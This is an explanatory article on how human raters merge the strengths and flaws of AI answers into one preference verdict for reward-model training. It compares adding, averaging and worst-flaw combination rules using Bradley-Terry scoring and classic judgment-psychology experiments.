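# How human raters combine the parts of a response into one preference judgment

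## What are the parts of a response, and how could they be combined?

Developers train AI assistants partly on human opinions of their answers. A rater, often a paid worker, reads a question and one or two candidate answers, then picks the better answer or gives a score, such as four out of five. Developers use many of these judgments to train a *reward model*, a program that takes a question and an answer and returns a single number. They then adjust the assistant so that its answers score higher. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

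Most answers have both good and bad parts. One answer may contain correct facts, a wrong date, a clear layout and an unnecessary paragraph. The rater notices some of this and gives one verdict. The *combination rule* is the function that turns the rater's impressions into that verdict. Psychologists proposed candidate rules long before language models existed, for judgments of job applicants, used cars and strangers described by a few adjectives. The same formulas can be applied to AI answers, but whether they fit has to be tested. It helps to see first how much their predictions differ.

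### From a choice to a score

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual record in a preference dataset as a prompt, the response the rater preferred and the response the rater rejected. Other datasets hold rankings of several responses, numerical ratings or written critiques. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* treats the choice between rating and comparing as the largest decision in collecting such data. A rater either scores a single response, say from 1 to 5, or sees two and marks a point on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". A five-point comparison scale has a tie in the middle, but the eight-point scale in Anthropic's early work has no midpoint, so the rater has to favor one response. Most developers train on the comparisons and commonly discard the strength of the preference, so "much better" and "slightly better" become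 the same binary label.

Some projects collect both ratings and comparisons from the same people. The annotators for *HelpSteer2-Preference: Complementing Ratings with Preferences* saw a prompt with two responses, rated each response on several five-point scales (including helpfulness and correctness), and also compared the two. Ratings can record how good each response is, which a comparison leaves out. As Lambert points out, all the answers shown may be wrong, and the chosen one may only be less wrong than the others.

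To get from choices to scores, most reward models rely on the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 and which sports analysts use to rank teams. It makes the probability of preferring answer A to answer B a logistic function of the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal scores give each answer a 50% probability of being preferred. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring answer a probability of 73%, a two-point lead 88% and a three-point lead 95%. The reward model scores both answers, the formula converts the gap into a probability for the rater's recorded choice, and training adjusts the model to raise that probability. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability, which is 0.69 when the scores are equal, 0.13 when the preferred answer leads by two points and 2.13 when it trails by two. Pairs that the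 model ranks in the wrong order therefore change it the most.

Only differences enter the formula, so adding ten to every score changes nothing. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, go further: for picking out the better answer, any scoring that keeps the true order would do as well. They also spell out what the usual reading of the model assumes. Each response has a fixed true score. Each annotator adds a personal bias to it and picks whichever response then comes out higher. The difference between an annotator's two biases follows a logistic distribution. (With a normal distribution in its place, the result is an older model by the psychologist Louis Thurstone.)

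Responses are also compared less often than players in sport. On a public chatbot leaderboard that Sun and colleagues describe, 130 models had been in more than 26,000 comparisons each on average, enough to score every model from its own results. A response in a preference dataset typically appears in one comparison, so the reward model has to predict its score from features of the text. To do that, it has to learn, in some form, what raters value.

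The formula has no term for the parts of an answer. It uses only one overall score for each of the two answers, so it can accept choices from a rater who adds up merits or from one who looks for the worst mistake. A separate section covers what the reward model learns under each rule.

### Attributes and segments

A part of a response can be an *attribute* or a *segment*. An attribute is a quality of the whole response, such as correctness, clarity or length. Lambert's lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* lists helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format, length and taste among the attributes that a reward model reduces to one number. A segment is a stretch of the response, such as a sentence, a step in a proof or a marked error. Lambert mentions datasets in which people label words or spans of text as good or bad, though developers don't often use them extensively.

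Instructions to raters are often about attributes of a response. The guidelines in *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) tell annotators to ignore the raw formatting marks for headings, lists and bold text. Judgment researchers would call this giving one attribute a weight of zero. Raters may not manage to follow such an instruction. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that a labeller may prefer a longer response because it looks more helpful, or reward confidence in a wrong answer.

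Describing a response by its segments overlaps with describing it by qualities of the whole, such as correctness. A wrong date is a segment, and it also lowers the correctness of the whole, so an analyst who enters both in the same sum counts the mistake twice. Someone also has to decide where each segment ends, and that decision can change the result. If a good passage worth 8 is counted as two good sentences worth 8 each, the sum doubles but the mean stays the same.

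Every response has some degree of clarity and correctness, so a list of attributes has the same length for every response, while the number of segments varies. Shanteau (1980), in *The Concept of Weight in Judgment and Decision Making*, draws a similar distinction between a used car, which a buyer can judge on mileage, styling and seating, and a basket of groceries, whose contents share no common attributes. Shanteau leaves the basket out because, in Shanteau's view, the idea of weight applies only to the car. A response divided into sentences is somewhere in between. It is one object with one purpose, but another sentence adds more content, as another item does to the basket.

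### Valuing, combining, answering

Anderson (1977), in *Note on functional measurement and data analysis*, drew judgment as a chain of three functions. With $S_i$ for the things the judge sees and $v_i$ for their values in the judge's mind, the chain is

$$v_i = V(S_i), \qquad r = I(v_1, v_2, \dots), \qquad R = M(r)$$

Valuation, $V$, gives each part a value, such as about −6 for the wrong date. Integration, $I$, merges these values into a private overall impression, $r$. Only this step is the combination rule. The response function, $M$, turns the impression into something observable, such as a 4 on a five-point scale or a click on answer A.

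Only the two ends of the chain can be observed, so it is easy to attribute a result to the wrong step. Two raters may value and combine everything alike and still differ in $M$ because one of them never gives a 5. If a rater doesn't know the date and misses the error, the error never enters the calculation, but the verdict looks lenient, as though good paragraphs had outweighed it.

Applying the chain to comparisons requires one more assumption, that the rater forms an impression of each answer separately and then picks the answer with the higher one. People can choose without giving either option an overall value of its own. Bettman, Johnson and Payne (1988), in *A Componential Analysis of Cognitive Effort in Choice*, describe a strategy in which a person compares the options on each attribute in turn, gives a point to the better one, and picks the option with more points.

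### The three rules

Each part has a value $v_i$, which is how good or bad it seems, and a weight $w_i$, which is how much it counts. Anderson (2016), in *Information Integration Theory*, calls confusing importance with value a popular pitfall. In Shanteau's example, the weight is how much mileage matters in general, and the value is how good or bad a particular car's mileage is.

Under the **adding rule** the judgment is the weighted sum of the parts:

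$$J = \sum_i w_i v_i$$

Under the **averaging rule** it is the weighted mean:

$$J = \frac{\sum_i w_i v_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Under the **worst-flaw rule** it is the value of the worst part:

$$J = \min_i v_i$$

The sum, the mean and the worst-flaw rule differ in how adding a part to a response changes the judgment. Under a sum, any part with a positive value raises the judgment. Under a mean, a new part raises it only if it is better than the average of the existing parts, so adding a mildly good paragraph to an excellent answer lowers the judgment. Under the worst-flaw rule, a new part can only lower the judgment or leave it unchanged.

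Birnbaum (2021), in *Multiattribute judgment*, writes the averaging rule with an extra term for the initial impression, the judgment a person would give with no information at all. It has its own value $s_0$ and a weight $w_0$, which measures how strongly it resists news:

$$J = \frac{w_0 s_0 + \sum_i w_i v_i}{w_0 + \sum_i w_i}$$

Adding and averaging are *compensatory*, meaning that strength in one part can make up for weakness in another. The worst-flaw rule is *non-compensatory* because improving other parts can't make up for the worst one. The conjunctive rule is similar but gives a yes-or-no result. Ogilvie (1978), in *Situational Influences on Nonlinear Information Processing*, credits it to the psychologist Hillel Einhorn. Bettman and colleagues state it for job candidates, where each attribute has a cutoff and a candidate who falls below any of them is rejected. If all the cutoffs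 are equal, this amounts to checking whether the worst part meets the cutoff.

In one problem from the same study, leadership has a weight of 6, creativity 4 and experience 2. One candidate scores 6, 6 and 3 on these attributes, and another scores 4, 7 and 4. The first candidate ranks higher whether the weighted scores are added (66 against 60) or averaged (5.5 against 5.0), because both sums are divided by the same total weight of 12. Adding and averaging always give the same order when the attributes and weights are fixed, so the number of parts has to vary to distinguish them. The worst-flaw rule can give a different order even with a fixed list. Here it favors the second candidate, whose lowest score is 4, over the first, whose lowest is 3.

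### Four responses

Suppose there are four answers to the same question, and every part carries equal weight. A consists of two excellent paragraphs. B has the same two paragraphs and a mildly useful aside. C has three excellent paragraphs and one serious error. D has two passable paragraphs.

| Response | Values of the parts | Sum | Mean | Worst part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8, 8 | 16 | 8 | 8 |
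| B | 8, 8, 3 | 19 | 6.33 | 3 |
| C | 8, 8, 8, −6 | 18 | 4.5 | −6 |
| D | 4, 4 | 8 | 4 | 4 |

From best to worst, adding gives B, C, A, D. Averaging gives A, B, C, D. The worst-flaw rule gives A, D, B, C.

The two compensatory rules differ greatly in how much they let excellent paragraphs offset C's error. An adder prefers C to A, because the third excellent paragraph adds more than the error subtracts. The error hurts C far more with an averager. C would need eight excellent paragraphs instead of three for its mean to pass B's, and no number of them would raise its mean to A's.

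A rater who compares these answers two at a time would choose as follows:

| Pair | Adding | Averaging | Worst flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | B | A | A |
| A or C | C | A | A |
| B or D | B | B | D |
| C or D | C | C | D |
| A or D | A | A | A |
| B or C | B | B | B |

The last two rows can't distinguish the rules, however many raters judge them. The first two separate adders from the other raters, and the middle two separate worst-flaw raters from the others. No single pair could separate all three rules, because a choice without ties has only two outcomes, but two pairs can. Given a choice between A and B and then between B and D, an adder picks B both times, an averager picks A and then B, and a worst-flaw rater picks A and then D. None of the six pairs separates averagers from both other groups, but a pair such as (5, 5, 5) and (4, 8) would, because (5, 5, 5) has the higher sum and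 the higher minimum but the lower mean.

All this assumes that the values are known. Comparing A with B separates adders from averagers only if the aside in B has positive value to the rater. If the rater regards a 4 as neutral and anything below it as a waste of time, every value drops by 4 when measured from that neutral point. The aside becomes −1, and the sums are 8, 7, 2 and 0. Adding then gives the order A, B, C, D, the same as averaging. So a rater who prefers A to B may be averaging, or may be adding and dislike padding. The initial impression can cause the opposite mistake. If an averager starts from a neutral 0 that weighs as much as four parts, A comes to 2.67 and B to 2.71, so the averager prefers B, as an adder would.

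There is middle ground between averaging and the worst-flaw rule as well. Birnbaum adds a term to the average that moves a share of the weight from the best part to the worst:

$$J = \text{average} + \omega\,(\max_i v_i - \min_i v_i), \qquad \omega < 0$$

Judgments of hypothetical COVID-19 vaccines by 104 students gave an $\omega$ of −0.21. With $\omega$ at −0.2 and no initial impression, the four responses score 8 for A, 5.33 for B, 4 for D and 1.7 for C. D now scores higher than C, and moving just 4% of the weight would have been enough for that. D still scores lower than B, and would even if all the weight of one of B's excellent paragraphs were moved to the aside. Someone who picks D over C may therefore be averaging with slightly more weight on the worst part. Picking D over B is much better evidence that the rater judges a response by its worst part alone.

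Real raters are also inconsistent. If the points in the table were Bradley-Terry scores, a rater who always added up the points would still choose C over B about 27% of the time.

### One rater, or many

The combination rule describes how one rater turns the parts of a response into a judgment. Pooling the verdicts of raters who disagree is a separate problem, which Lambert assigns to social choice theory, the study of voting and collective decisions. Work on pooling takes the individual verdicts as given. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), for example, turns annotators' votes on a pair into the fraction who preferred each response. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers must first establish what a single annotation measures, since people often give answers without holding a real opinion. When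 they removed the most inconsistent annotators from their data, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

Pooling votes can also hide the rules that individual raters use. If one rater adds, one averages and one judges by the worst flaw, their majority votes on the six pairs above rank the responses A, B, C, D from best to worst. Averaging gives the same order, even though only one of the three raters averages.

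## How can a combination rule be inferred from judgments?

Almost any single judgment is consistent with every combination rule, so a researcher needs many judgments from a rater to infer which rule that rater uses. In a factorial experiment, the researcher writes the responses and varies each part independently of the others. In policy capturing, the researcher collects judgments of ordinary responses and uses regression to estimate how much each feature counted. Experiments give clearer evidence about the rule, but policy capturing can use data that AI developers already have.

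### Parallel lines

Suppose a rater scores four versions of one answer. Correctness is worth either 2 or 8 to this rater, and clarity either 4 or 8. With equal weights, an improvement in clarity from 4 to 8 changes the judgment as follows:

| Rule | When correctness is 2 | When correctness is 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 6 → 10 | 12 → 16 |
| Mean | 3 → 5 | 6 → 8 |
| Worst part | 2 → 2 | 4 → 8 |

We can plot the ratings with clarity on the horizontal axis and one line for each level of correctness. An adder's two lines both climb by 4 and an averager's both climb by 2, so each rater's lines are parallel. The worst-flaw rule gives one flat line and one steep one, because better clarity doesn't raise the rating of an answer when correctness is already its weakest part. Statisticians call it an interaction when the lines aren't parallel.

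The algebra is short. If $s_i$ is the value of correctness at level $i$ and $t_j$ the value of clarity at level $j$, an adding-type rule gives

$$J_{ij} = c + w_1 s_i + w_2 t_j$$

Moving from one level of clarity to the next changes the judgment by $w_2(t_2 - t_1)$, and correctness does not appear in that expression.

The researcher doesn't need to know the 2s and 8s beforehand. If the lines are parallel, the average rating at each level of correctness gives the value of that level, up to the choice of a unit and a zero point. This method, called functional measurement, uses the same data to test the rule and measure the values. It works only if the rater follows the rule, so Anderson wants a statistical test of how well the rule fits.

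However, a sum and a mean both produce parallel lines. Every mean in the table is half the corresponding sum, and nobody knows the size of a rater's private points, so the same ratings fit both adding with weights of one half and averaging two equally weighted parts. In one experiment from *Information Processing in Attitude Formation and Change* (Bettman, Capon and Lutz, 1975), 61% of 73 students rated imaginary brands in a way that exactly or nearly fit adding. The researchers call this support for adding misleading because equal-weight averaging would have produced the same pattern.

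Their next experiment varied the number of parts. Each profile told students how likely a brand was to have some quality and how good or bad that quality was, and the product of the two numbers gave the quality's contribution. Some profiles had a single quality contributing +4 or −4. Others added a second, milder quality worth +1, 0 or −1. The two rules predict these judgments:

| Rule and first quality | Alone | With +1 | With 0 | With −1 |
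|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding, +4 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Adding, −4 | −4 | −3 | −4 | −5 |
| Averaging, +4 | 4 | 2.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Averaging, −4 | −4 | −1.5 | −2 | −2.5 |

A rater who adds keeps the good and bad brands 8 points apart throughout, but for a rater who averages, the gap falls to 4 once a second quality appears, because the first quality then has only half the weight.

Bettman and colleagues analyzed the 90 students, out of 167, whose other ratings met the assumptions of the test. Among brands with two qualities, the interaction explained about 1% of the variance in ratings. Including brands with one quality raised this to about 9%. Average ratings moved toward the middle whenever a second quality appeared, so even a mildly bad quality raised the rating of a very bad brand, whereas a rater who added the qualities together would have lowered it. The task was artificial, though, and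 the researchers worried that low involvement might push people toward simple strategies.

### Curved rating scales

This inference assumes that equal steps in a rater's impression produce equal steps in the rating. An adder who is reluctant to give high marks might have impressions of 6, 10, 12 and 16 for the four versions above. If each rating is the square of the impression divided by 32, the ratings are about 1.1, 3.1, 4.5 and 8. Clarity then seems to add 2 points to the incorrect answer and 3.5 to the correct one. The lines diverge, and an analyst could easily conclude that this rater lets flaws dominate. Conversely, a rater who multiplies the parts will produce parallel lines if the ratings follow the logarithm of the impression, and could be mistaken for an adder.

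Birnbaum (1974), in *The Nonadditivity of Personality Impressions*, tried to distinguish a real interaction between traits from one produced by a rating scale whose steps don't match equal differences in liking. In the first of four experiments, 300 students rated how much they would like a person described by two adjectives. For nearly nine in ten students, either adjective made less difference when the other was unfavorable. But mathematically rescaling the ratings removed most of this interaction, so the students might still have been adding the values of the two adjectives. The same pattern appeared when the scale was reversed, and when raters instead marked a line or matched each person to one on a list. These results made it less likely that one particular scale had produced the interaction, but they did not rule out a distortion common to all the response methods.

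The third experiment added a second task to check whether people used the rating scale evenly. Ninety students rated people described by two adjectives, as before, and also rated the difference in likableness between two people described by one adjective each, on a scale with the same nine points. The difference ratings gave nearly parallel lines, as they should if people subtract one value from the other and use the scale evenly. The lines for the combination ratings fanned out again, and any rescaling that made them parallel would have made the lines for the difference ratings less parallel.

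The argument from the last experiment relies only on the order of the ratings. If "loyal" replaces "malicious" in a description of someone who is also understanding, and in a description of someone who is also obnoxious, adding and constant-weight averaging both imply that the two people improve by the same amount. On a scale where 5 meant no difference, students rated the first improvement at 7.58 and the second at 6.37. Over several comparisons of this kind, 170 of 195 students mostly showed the same pattern and 12 mostly showed the opposite. Stretching the scale cannot make unequal differences equal, so the interaction was in the impressions themselves. Whether it comes from extra weight on bad traits is discussed later.

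Graded comparisons of AI answers, with labels such as "much better" and "slightly better", are difference ratings too. Most developers discard these labels, but a researcher could use them to test whether improving clarity helps a correct answer as much as an incorrect one. If raters only choose the better answer, the researcher has to assume a response function, usually the Bradley-Terry formula, and if that formula is wrong, the error can look like an interaction.

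### Capturing a rater's policy

Policy capturing is older than functional measurement. Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), traces the idea to a 1923 article by Henry Wallace, later US vice-president, who suggested linear models to analyze "what is on the corn judge's mind". For a rater of AI answers, the model would be

$$J_n = b_0 + \sum_k b_k x_{nk} + e_n$$

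where $x_{nk}$ is feature $k$ of response $n$ (its length, say, or its number of factual errors), $b_k$ is the estimated weight and $e_n$ is whatever the model fails to explain.

The theory behind this is the *lens model* of the psychologist Egon Brunswik, which Kenneth Hammond applied to clinical judgment in the 1950s. A judge usually can't observe what matters directly and has to rely on cues. For example, a rater who doesn't know whether an answer is true may rely on its confident tone, citations and tidy layout. Brunswik compared the cues to a lens, with the truth on one side and the judgment on the other. A researcher can run one regression to predict the truth from the cues and another to predict the rater's judgment from the same cues. If citations predict correctness only weakly but have a large weight in the judgments, the rater relies on them too much. Only the second regression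 describes the rater's combination rule.

Dawes gives a rule of thumb that a regression model needs as many as 15 or 20 observations per feature before its fitted weights predict new cases better than equal weights. For ten features, that means 150 to 200 verdicts, all from one rater if the aim is to find that rater's rule. Pooling verdicts from several raters makes that number easier to reach but mixes their rules together.

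Natural responses also tend to be good or bad in several ways at once; thorough answers, for example, are usually long. If two features correlate at 0.9, the standard error of each weight is about 2.3 times what it would be if they were unrelated. The regression may then show clearly that length and thoroughness together matter but give little indication of how much each contributes. More verdicts reduce this uncertainty, but they don't correct the bias from leaving a feature out. If correctness is missing from the model and correct answers tend to be clearer, the regression attributes some of the effect of correctness to clarity.

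### The halo effect

Features such as clarity are hard to count, so analysts often ask people to rate them. When the same annotator also gives an overall verdict, as in HelpSteer2-Preference, they may have based the attribute ratings on their overall impression. Regressing the verdict on the ratings may therefore not show how the annotator combined the attributes.

This is the *halo effect*. According to Highbrow's *The Halo Effect*, the psychologist Edward Thorndike named it in 1920 after noticing that officers' ratings of soldiers on different qualities were strongly correlated. Such correlations don't prove that one rating influences another, because good qualities may really occur together. In *The Halo Effect*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) tested the direction of influence by experiment. They showed 118 students a videotaped interview with a Belgian instructor, who acted warm and flexible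 in one version and cold and rigid in the other. Students liked the warm instructor much more (5.48 against 3.18 on an eight-point scale). Most of them also found his appearance and mannerisms appealing, while most of those who saw the cold version found them irritating. Opinions of his accent were mixed among students who saw the warm version and very negative among those who saw the cold one.

He might have smiled more when he was being nice, so Nisbett and Wilson showed both tapes without sound to 34 other students, who rated his appearance and mannerisms almost the same in both. Students who had seen the cold version with sound tended to report that his accent, looks and mannerisms had made them like him less, when in fact disliking him had lowered their ratings of those traits.

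A rater who cares only about correctness may find a serious error and mark the answer down for clarity as well. A regression on that rater's own ratings can then give weight to clarity even though it didn't affect the preference, particularly if the correctness ratings are noisy. The regression will probably still fit very well, because the rater's overall judgment influenced the ratings used to predict it. Taking the attribute ratings from a different group helps only somewhat, because those people also form overall impressions, often similar ones. Counted features such as length avoid the problem.

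### Why a good linear fit proves little

Linear models usually predict judgments well, and this can look like evidence that judges add. It mostly isn't. Take a rater who follows the worst-flaw rule exactly, and suppose that correctness and clarity vary independently and evenly between 0 and 10. The best linear approximation to this rater's verdicts is

$$\hat{J} = -1.67 + 0.5\,x_1 + 0.5\,x_2$$

When a rater's verdict depends only on the worse of two attributes, a fitted weighted average still explains 75% of the variance, a correlation of 0.87 with the true verdicts. Both fitted weights are one half, as an analyst would expect from someone averaging two equally important attributes. These figures are for unrelated attributes. If the attributes rise and fall together, the fit improves because the worse score and the average become nearly the same.

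Uneven answers distinguish the two rules. The linear model predicts 3.3 both for an answer worth 10 on correctness and 0 on clarity and for an answer worth 5 on each. The worst-flaw rater gives the first answer a 0 and the second a 5. In a dataset where good qualities go together, answers like the first are rare, so they barely affect an overall measure of fit.

Dawes explains that linear models do well when increasing a feature always moves the outcome in the same direction, whatever the other features are. Sums and averages of attributes meet that condition, and the worst-flaw rule roughly does, since improving an attribute never hurts. The model can do well even if its weights are wrong. In one of Dawes's examples, a regression predicted professors' ratings of graduate students from test scores, grades and the selectivity of their colleges. Its predictions correlated 0.38 with the ratings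 of students it had not been fitted to, while weighting the three predictors equally gave a correlation of 0.48. A model can therefore be useful for prediction and still be a poor guide to how the judge reached the rating. The psychologist Paul Hoffman called such models *paramorphic*, meaning that they simulate a judgment without describing the mental process behind it.

In Birnbaum's first experiment, the interaction accounted for only 5% of the total variance in the ratings, so a purely additive model would have seemed to fit very well. But most of the individual students departed from that model in the same way.

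### Inserting one part

For AI answers, the most informative design would be to add or remove one part of known value and measure how the verdict changes. The researcher controls what varies, so nothing else has to change with it, and the researcher doesn't need the rater's own attribute scores. Other people can judge the part's value beforehand.

It matters that the same part goes into both a strong answer and a weak one. Suppose the strong answer has two parts worth 8 each and the weak answer two parts worth 1 each, and the researcher inserts a mildly useful aside:

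| Rater | Change in the strong answer | Change in the weak answer |
|---|---|---|
| Adds, values the aside at 4 | +4 | +4 |
| Adds, dislikes padding, values the aside at −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Averages, values the aside at 4 | −1.33 | +1 |
| Judges by the worst part, values the aside at 4 | −4 | 0 |

When material is added only to a strong answer, a rater who averages the parts is hard to distinguish from one who adds them up and dislikes padding. Adding the same material to a weak answer separates the two, because an adder's rating must move in the same direction both times, whereas an averager's can move in opposite directions. A curved rating scale can change the size of these shifts but not their direction.

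A rater who averages can still look like one who adds if the initial impression has a lot of weight, as happened with the four responses earlier. Suppose the initial impression is again a neutral 0 that weighs as much as four parts. The aside then raises the ratings of both answers, and the only sign of averaging is that the gap between them narrows from 2.33 to 2. To detect that narrowing, the researcher needs a scale with even steps, and so needs to check the steps with a method like Birnbaum's difference ratings.

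Raters probably shouldn't see the two versions side by side, because only the aside differs and they would end up judging whether it is any good. It would be safer to compare each version with the same third answer, using different raters for each, and see how the two versions' shares of the votes differ.

The aside also has to mean the same thing in both places, which is hard to ensure. Birnbaum's students generally preferred self-confident people to shy ones, but they liked a self-confident, malicious person less than a shy, malicious one. Similarly, a caveat that helps one answer may repeat or contradict something in another. The experiment therefore needs many different insertions across many questions. Deleting a passage avoids having to write one, but a later sentence may then refer to the deleted text.

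Inserting several asides, one after another, would reveal more about the shape of the rule. If each aside is worth 4, an adder's judgment of the strong answer rises by 4 every time. An averager's judgment falls from 8 to 6.67, then to 6, 5.6 and 5.33, dropping by less each time. A worst-flaw rater's judgment drops to 4 at the first aside and stays there.

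## Do people average or add?

Most of the evidence for averaging comes from experiments on first impressions. In 1965, Anderson asked people to rate imaginary people, each described by two or four trait words. Two extreme traits plus two moderate ones made a less extreme impression than the two extreme traits alone. If people added the values of the traits, the moderate ones should have made the impression more extreme, since even a moderately good trait has positive value.

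This result could also come from people who add but find "moderately good" words slightly bad. Another of Anderson's experiments is hard to explain that way. People judged the statesmanship of US presidents from one or two short biographical paragraphs. A middling paragraph raised the judgment when paired with an unfavorable one and lowered it when paired with a favorable one. Adding can't produce both effects, whatever value the middling paragraph has. The participants did read prose, though they rated the president and not the writing.

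The same thing happens with numbers. Levin (1974), in *Averaging processes in ratings and choices based on numerical information*, showed people sets of prices, described as samples from grocery stores. The participants rated how desirable each store would be to shop at and chose between pairs of stores. Some sets contained only favorable or only unfavorable prices, and others had neutral prices mixed in. The neutral prices made people's responses less extreme. If people had been adding, these prices should have had no effect, because a neutral price contributes nothing to a sum.

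### The set-size effect

Adding traits of equal value often changes people's judgments, which a plain average can't explain because the mean of four traits worth 8 is the same as the mean of one. In Levin's second experiment, people responded more strongly when they saw a larger number of favorable or unfavorable prices. Levin, Schmidt and Norman, in *Person preference choices*, found this *set-size effect* in choices as well. Asked which of two persons they would rather have as a friend, people tended to pick the one described by more adjectives if the adjectives were positive, and the one described by fewer if they were negative.

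That looks like adding. Averaging can reproduce it, though, if people average the new information with an initial impression, which has its own value $s_0$ and weight $w_0$, as in the formula given earlier. Suppose the initial impression is a neutral 0 and weighs as much as one part. The two rules then give:

| Values of the parts | Sum | Average with initial impression |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 4 |
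| 8, 8 | 16 | 5.3 |
| 8, 8, 8, 8 | 32 | 6.4 |
| 8, 8, 4, 4 | 24 | 4.8 |

The first three rows show the set-size effect under both rules. As good parts outweigh the neutral starting point, the averager's judgment approaches 8 without reaching it. The last row is Anderson's 1965 comparison. Adding two moderate parts lowers the averager's judgment from 5.3 to 4.8 and raises the adder's from 16 to 24. An adder whose rating scale flattens toward the top could produce the first three rows, but no such scale turns a higher sum into a lower rating. The drop is therefore much better evidence of which rule people use than the set-size effect is.

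It helps to rewrite the formula as a running adjustment. If $R$ is the judgment so far and $W$ is all the weight behind it, including the initial impression, then a new part with value $s$ and weight $w$ gives

$$R_{\text{new}} = \frac{W R + w s}{W + w} = R + \frac{w}{W + w}\,(s - R)$$

So a part helps if it is better than the current judgment, which may be well below the average of the parts already there. This is why the averager with a heavy initial impression preferred B to A in the earlier example of four responses. The two excellent paragraphs had raised the judgment only to 2.67, so an aside worth 3 raised it further. A mediocre addition lowers the judgment most when the reader already rates the answer highly.

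The steps also have to shrink as $W$ grows. If they shrink too slowly, later parts get too much weight, and if they shrink too fast, early parts do. Both seem to happen. *Averaging Rules and Adjustment Processes*, a report on how people draw conclusions from samples, describes a strong tendency to give later evidence more weight. Anderson found the opposite with lists of adjectives: the last words influenced liking the least. A rater's average over a long answer may therefore depend on where a weak paragraph appears.

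The initial impression may be too convenient for the theory, because nobody observes it directly. People may instead be guessing at what they haven't been told. In *Information integration in price-quality tradeoffs*, Levin, Johnson and Faraone asked people how satisfied they would expect to be with ground beef, given its price, its quality or both. When the quality was missing, some people seemed to infer it from the price, while others seemed to fill in the same value every time. The set-size effect is reliable when each person rates both short and long descriptions, but it has often been absent when different people rate them.

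*Set-size effect in impression formation as a function of set homogeneity-heterogeneity*, by Singh, reports an exception that is harder to reconcile with averaging. Thirty people rated the likableness of imaginary persons with four or eight traits, all positive or all negative, in sets that were either homogeneous or heterogeneous. The averaging formula predicts a similar set-size effect for both kinds of set, because it uses only the total of the weighted values. If the traits average 6, and the neutral start again weighs as much as one trait, the judgment should rise from 4.8 with four traits to 5.3 with eight, however varied the traits are. Singh found the effect in the homogeneous sets but no sign of it in the heterogeneous ones.

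With mixed traits, the ratings didn't change reliably when the number of traits went from four to eight. This counts against averaging with a fixed initial impression, and even more against adding, since doubling the traits would double the sum. Setting $w_0$, the weight on the initial impression, to zero would fit the mixed sets but not the homogeneous ones. A consistent set may make people more confident that the next trait will be like the last, which the formula has no term for.

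### Irrelevant facts

If people average, an irrelevant fact with a neutral value pulls their judgment toward the middle whenever they give it any weight. Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley reported a pattern like this in 1981, and it became known as the *dilution effect*. In *Accountability* (1989), Tetlock and Boettger say that people in this research made confident predictions about a student's grades after learning that he studied 3 or 31 hours a week. Their predictions became more moderate, sometimes dramatically so, when they also learned something irrelevant, such as how many plants he kept.

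Tetlock and Boettger repeated the experiment with 160 students, ten in each condition. Participants could predict a grade average of 3.0 if they thought they knew nothing useful about the student they were judging. When they knew only how many hours he studied, their predictions moved an average of 0.575 points away from 3.0. Adding some irrelevant facts, such as that his friends think he is honest and that he plays tennis a few times a month, reduced this to 0.315 points. In a pretest, at least 80% of raters had judged each fact to be of no value for predicting grades, and a separate group had confirmed that the facts weren't signs of an average student either.

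The half of the participants who expected to explain their impressions in a taped interview afterwards diluted much more, from 0.62 to 0.11. In a second task, about whether a patient was likely to be a child abuser, the distance from the midpoint of the scale fell from 2.35 to 1.45 among participants who expected no interview and from 2.55 to 0.45 among those who expected one. When all the facts were relevant and pointed the same way, participants who had to account for themselves made predictions at least as extreme as the others', so caution alone doesn't explain the difference. They seem to have tried harder to use every fact. One decided that a student who had never dated anyone for more than two months must be emotionally unstable, and so a poor student. Another took his cheerfulness for superficiality. Raters of AI answers who have to justify their verdicts might similarly find meaning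 in sentences they would otherwise have skipped.

These comments also cast doubt on whether dilution is averaging at all. People may have given the irrelevant facts values of their own, in which case the change came at the valuation step and is little evidence about the combination rule. Peters and Rothbart, in *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect*, argue that irrelevant facts matter because they make the person being judged seem a better or worse fit to a category, such as the lazy student. Facts that fit the category can then strengthen a prediction, which a neutral value in an average can't do. According to *The conversational basis for the dilution effect*, people also assume that whatever someone tells them is relevant, as it usually is in conversation.

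The dilution effect may not exist in its original setting. Highhouse, Freier and colleagues (2022), in *Failure to replicate the basic dilution effect in performance prediction*, found no dilution in a preregistered version of the grades task with 796 participants and a range of different facts. Because their sample was larger than the original, theirs is the better estimate for predictions of grades. Their result doesn't refute averaging, because people who give a useless fact no weight will leave it out of an average too. But it does mean that the case for averaging has to rest on parts that people regard as relevant and mildly good, rather than on the dilution effect.

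### The presenter's paradox

In *The Presenter's Paradox*, Weaver, Garcia and Schwarz (2011) tested their suspicion that people average when they judge a package but add when they put one together. In each of their first four studies, some participants chose whether to include a mildly favorable extra in a package. Others judged the package either with or without the extra.

| Main item | Mild extra | Judgment without extra | Judgment with extra | Presenters who included it |
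|---|---|---|---|---|
| iPod and cover | One free song | $242 | $177 | 11 of 12 |
| Hotel with five-star pool | Three-star restaurant | $109 a night | $92 a night | 54 of 75 |
| $750 fine for littering | Two hours of community service | Severity 5.83 | Severity 5.22 | 25 of 29 |
| $1,750 tuition credit | $15 for textbooks | Generosity 4.29 | Generosity 3.34 | 32 of 50 |

The dollar figures are what people said they would pay, and the others are ratings on seven-point scales. The fine is a useful case because both parts of the penalty are bad. Someone who adds should find a fine plus community service more severe than the fine alone, but these students found it less severe, just as the moderate traits had softened the effect of Anderson's extreme ones. The scholarship is useful because both parts are money, so people don't have to compare unlike things such as a restaurant and a pool, and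 they are unlikely to dislike the $15.

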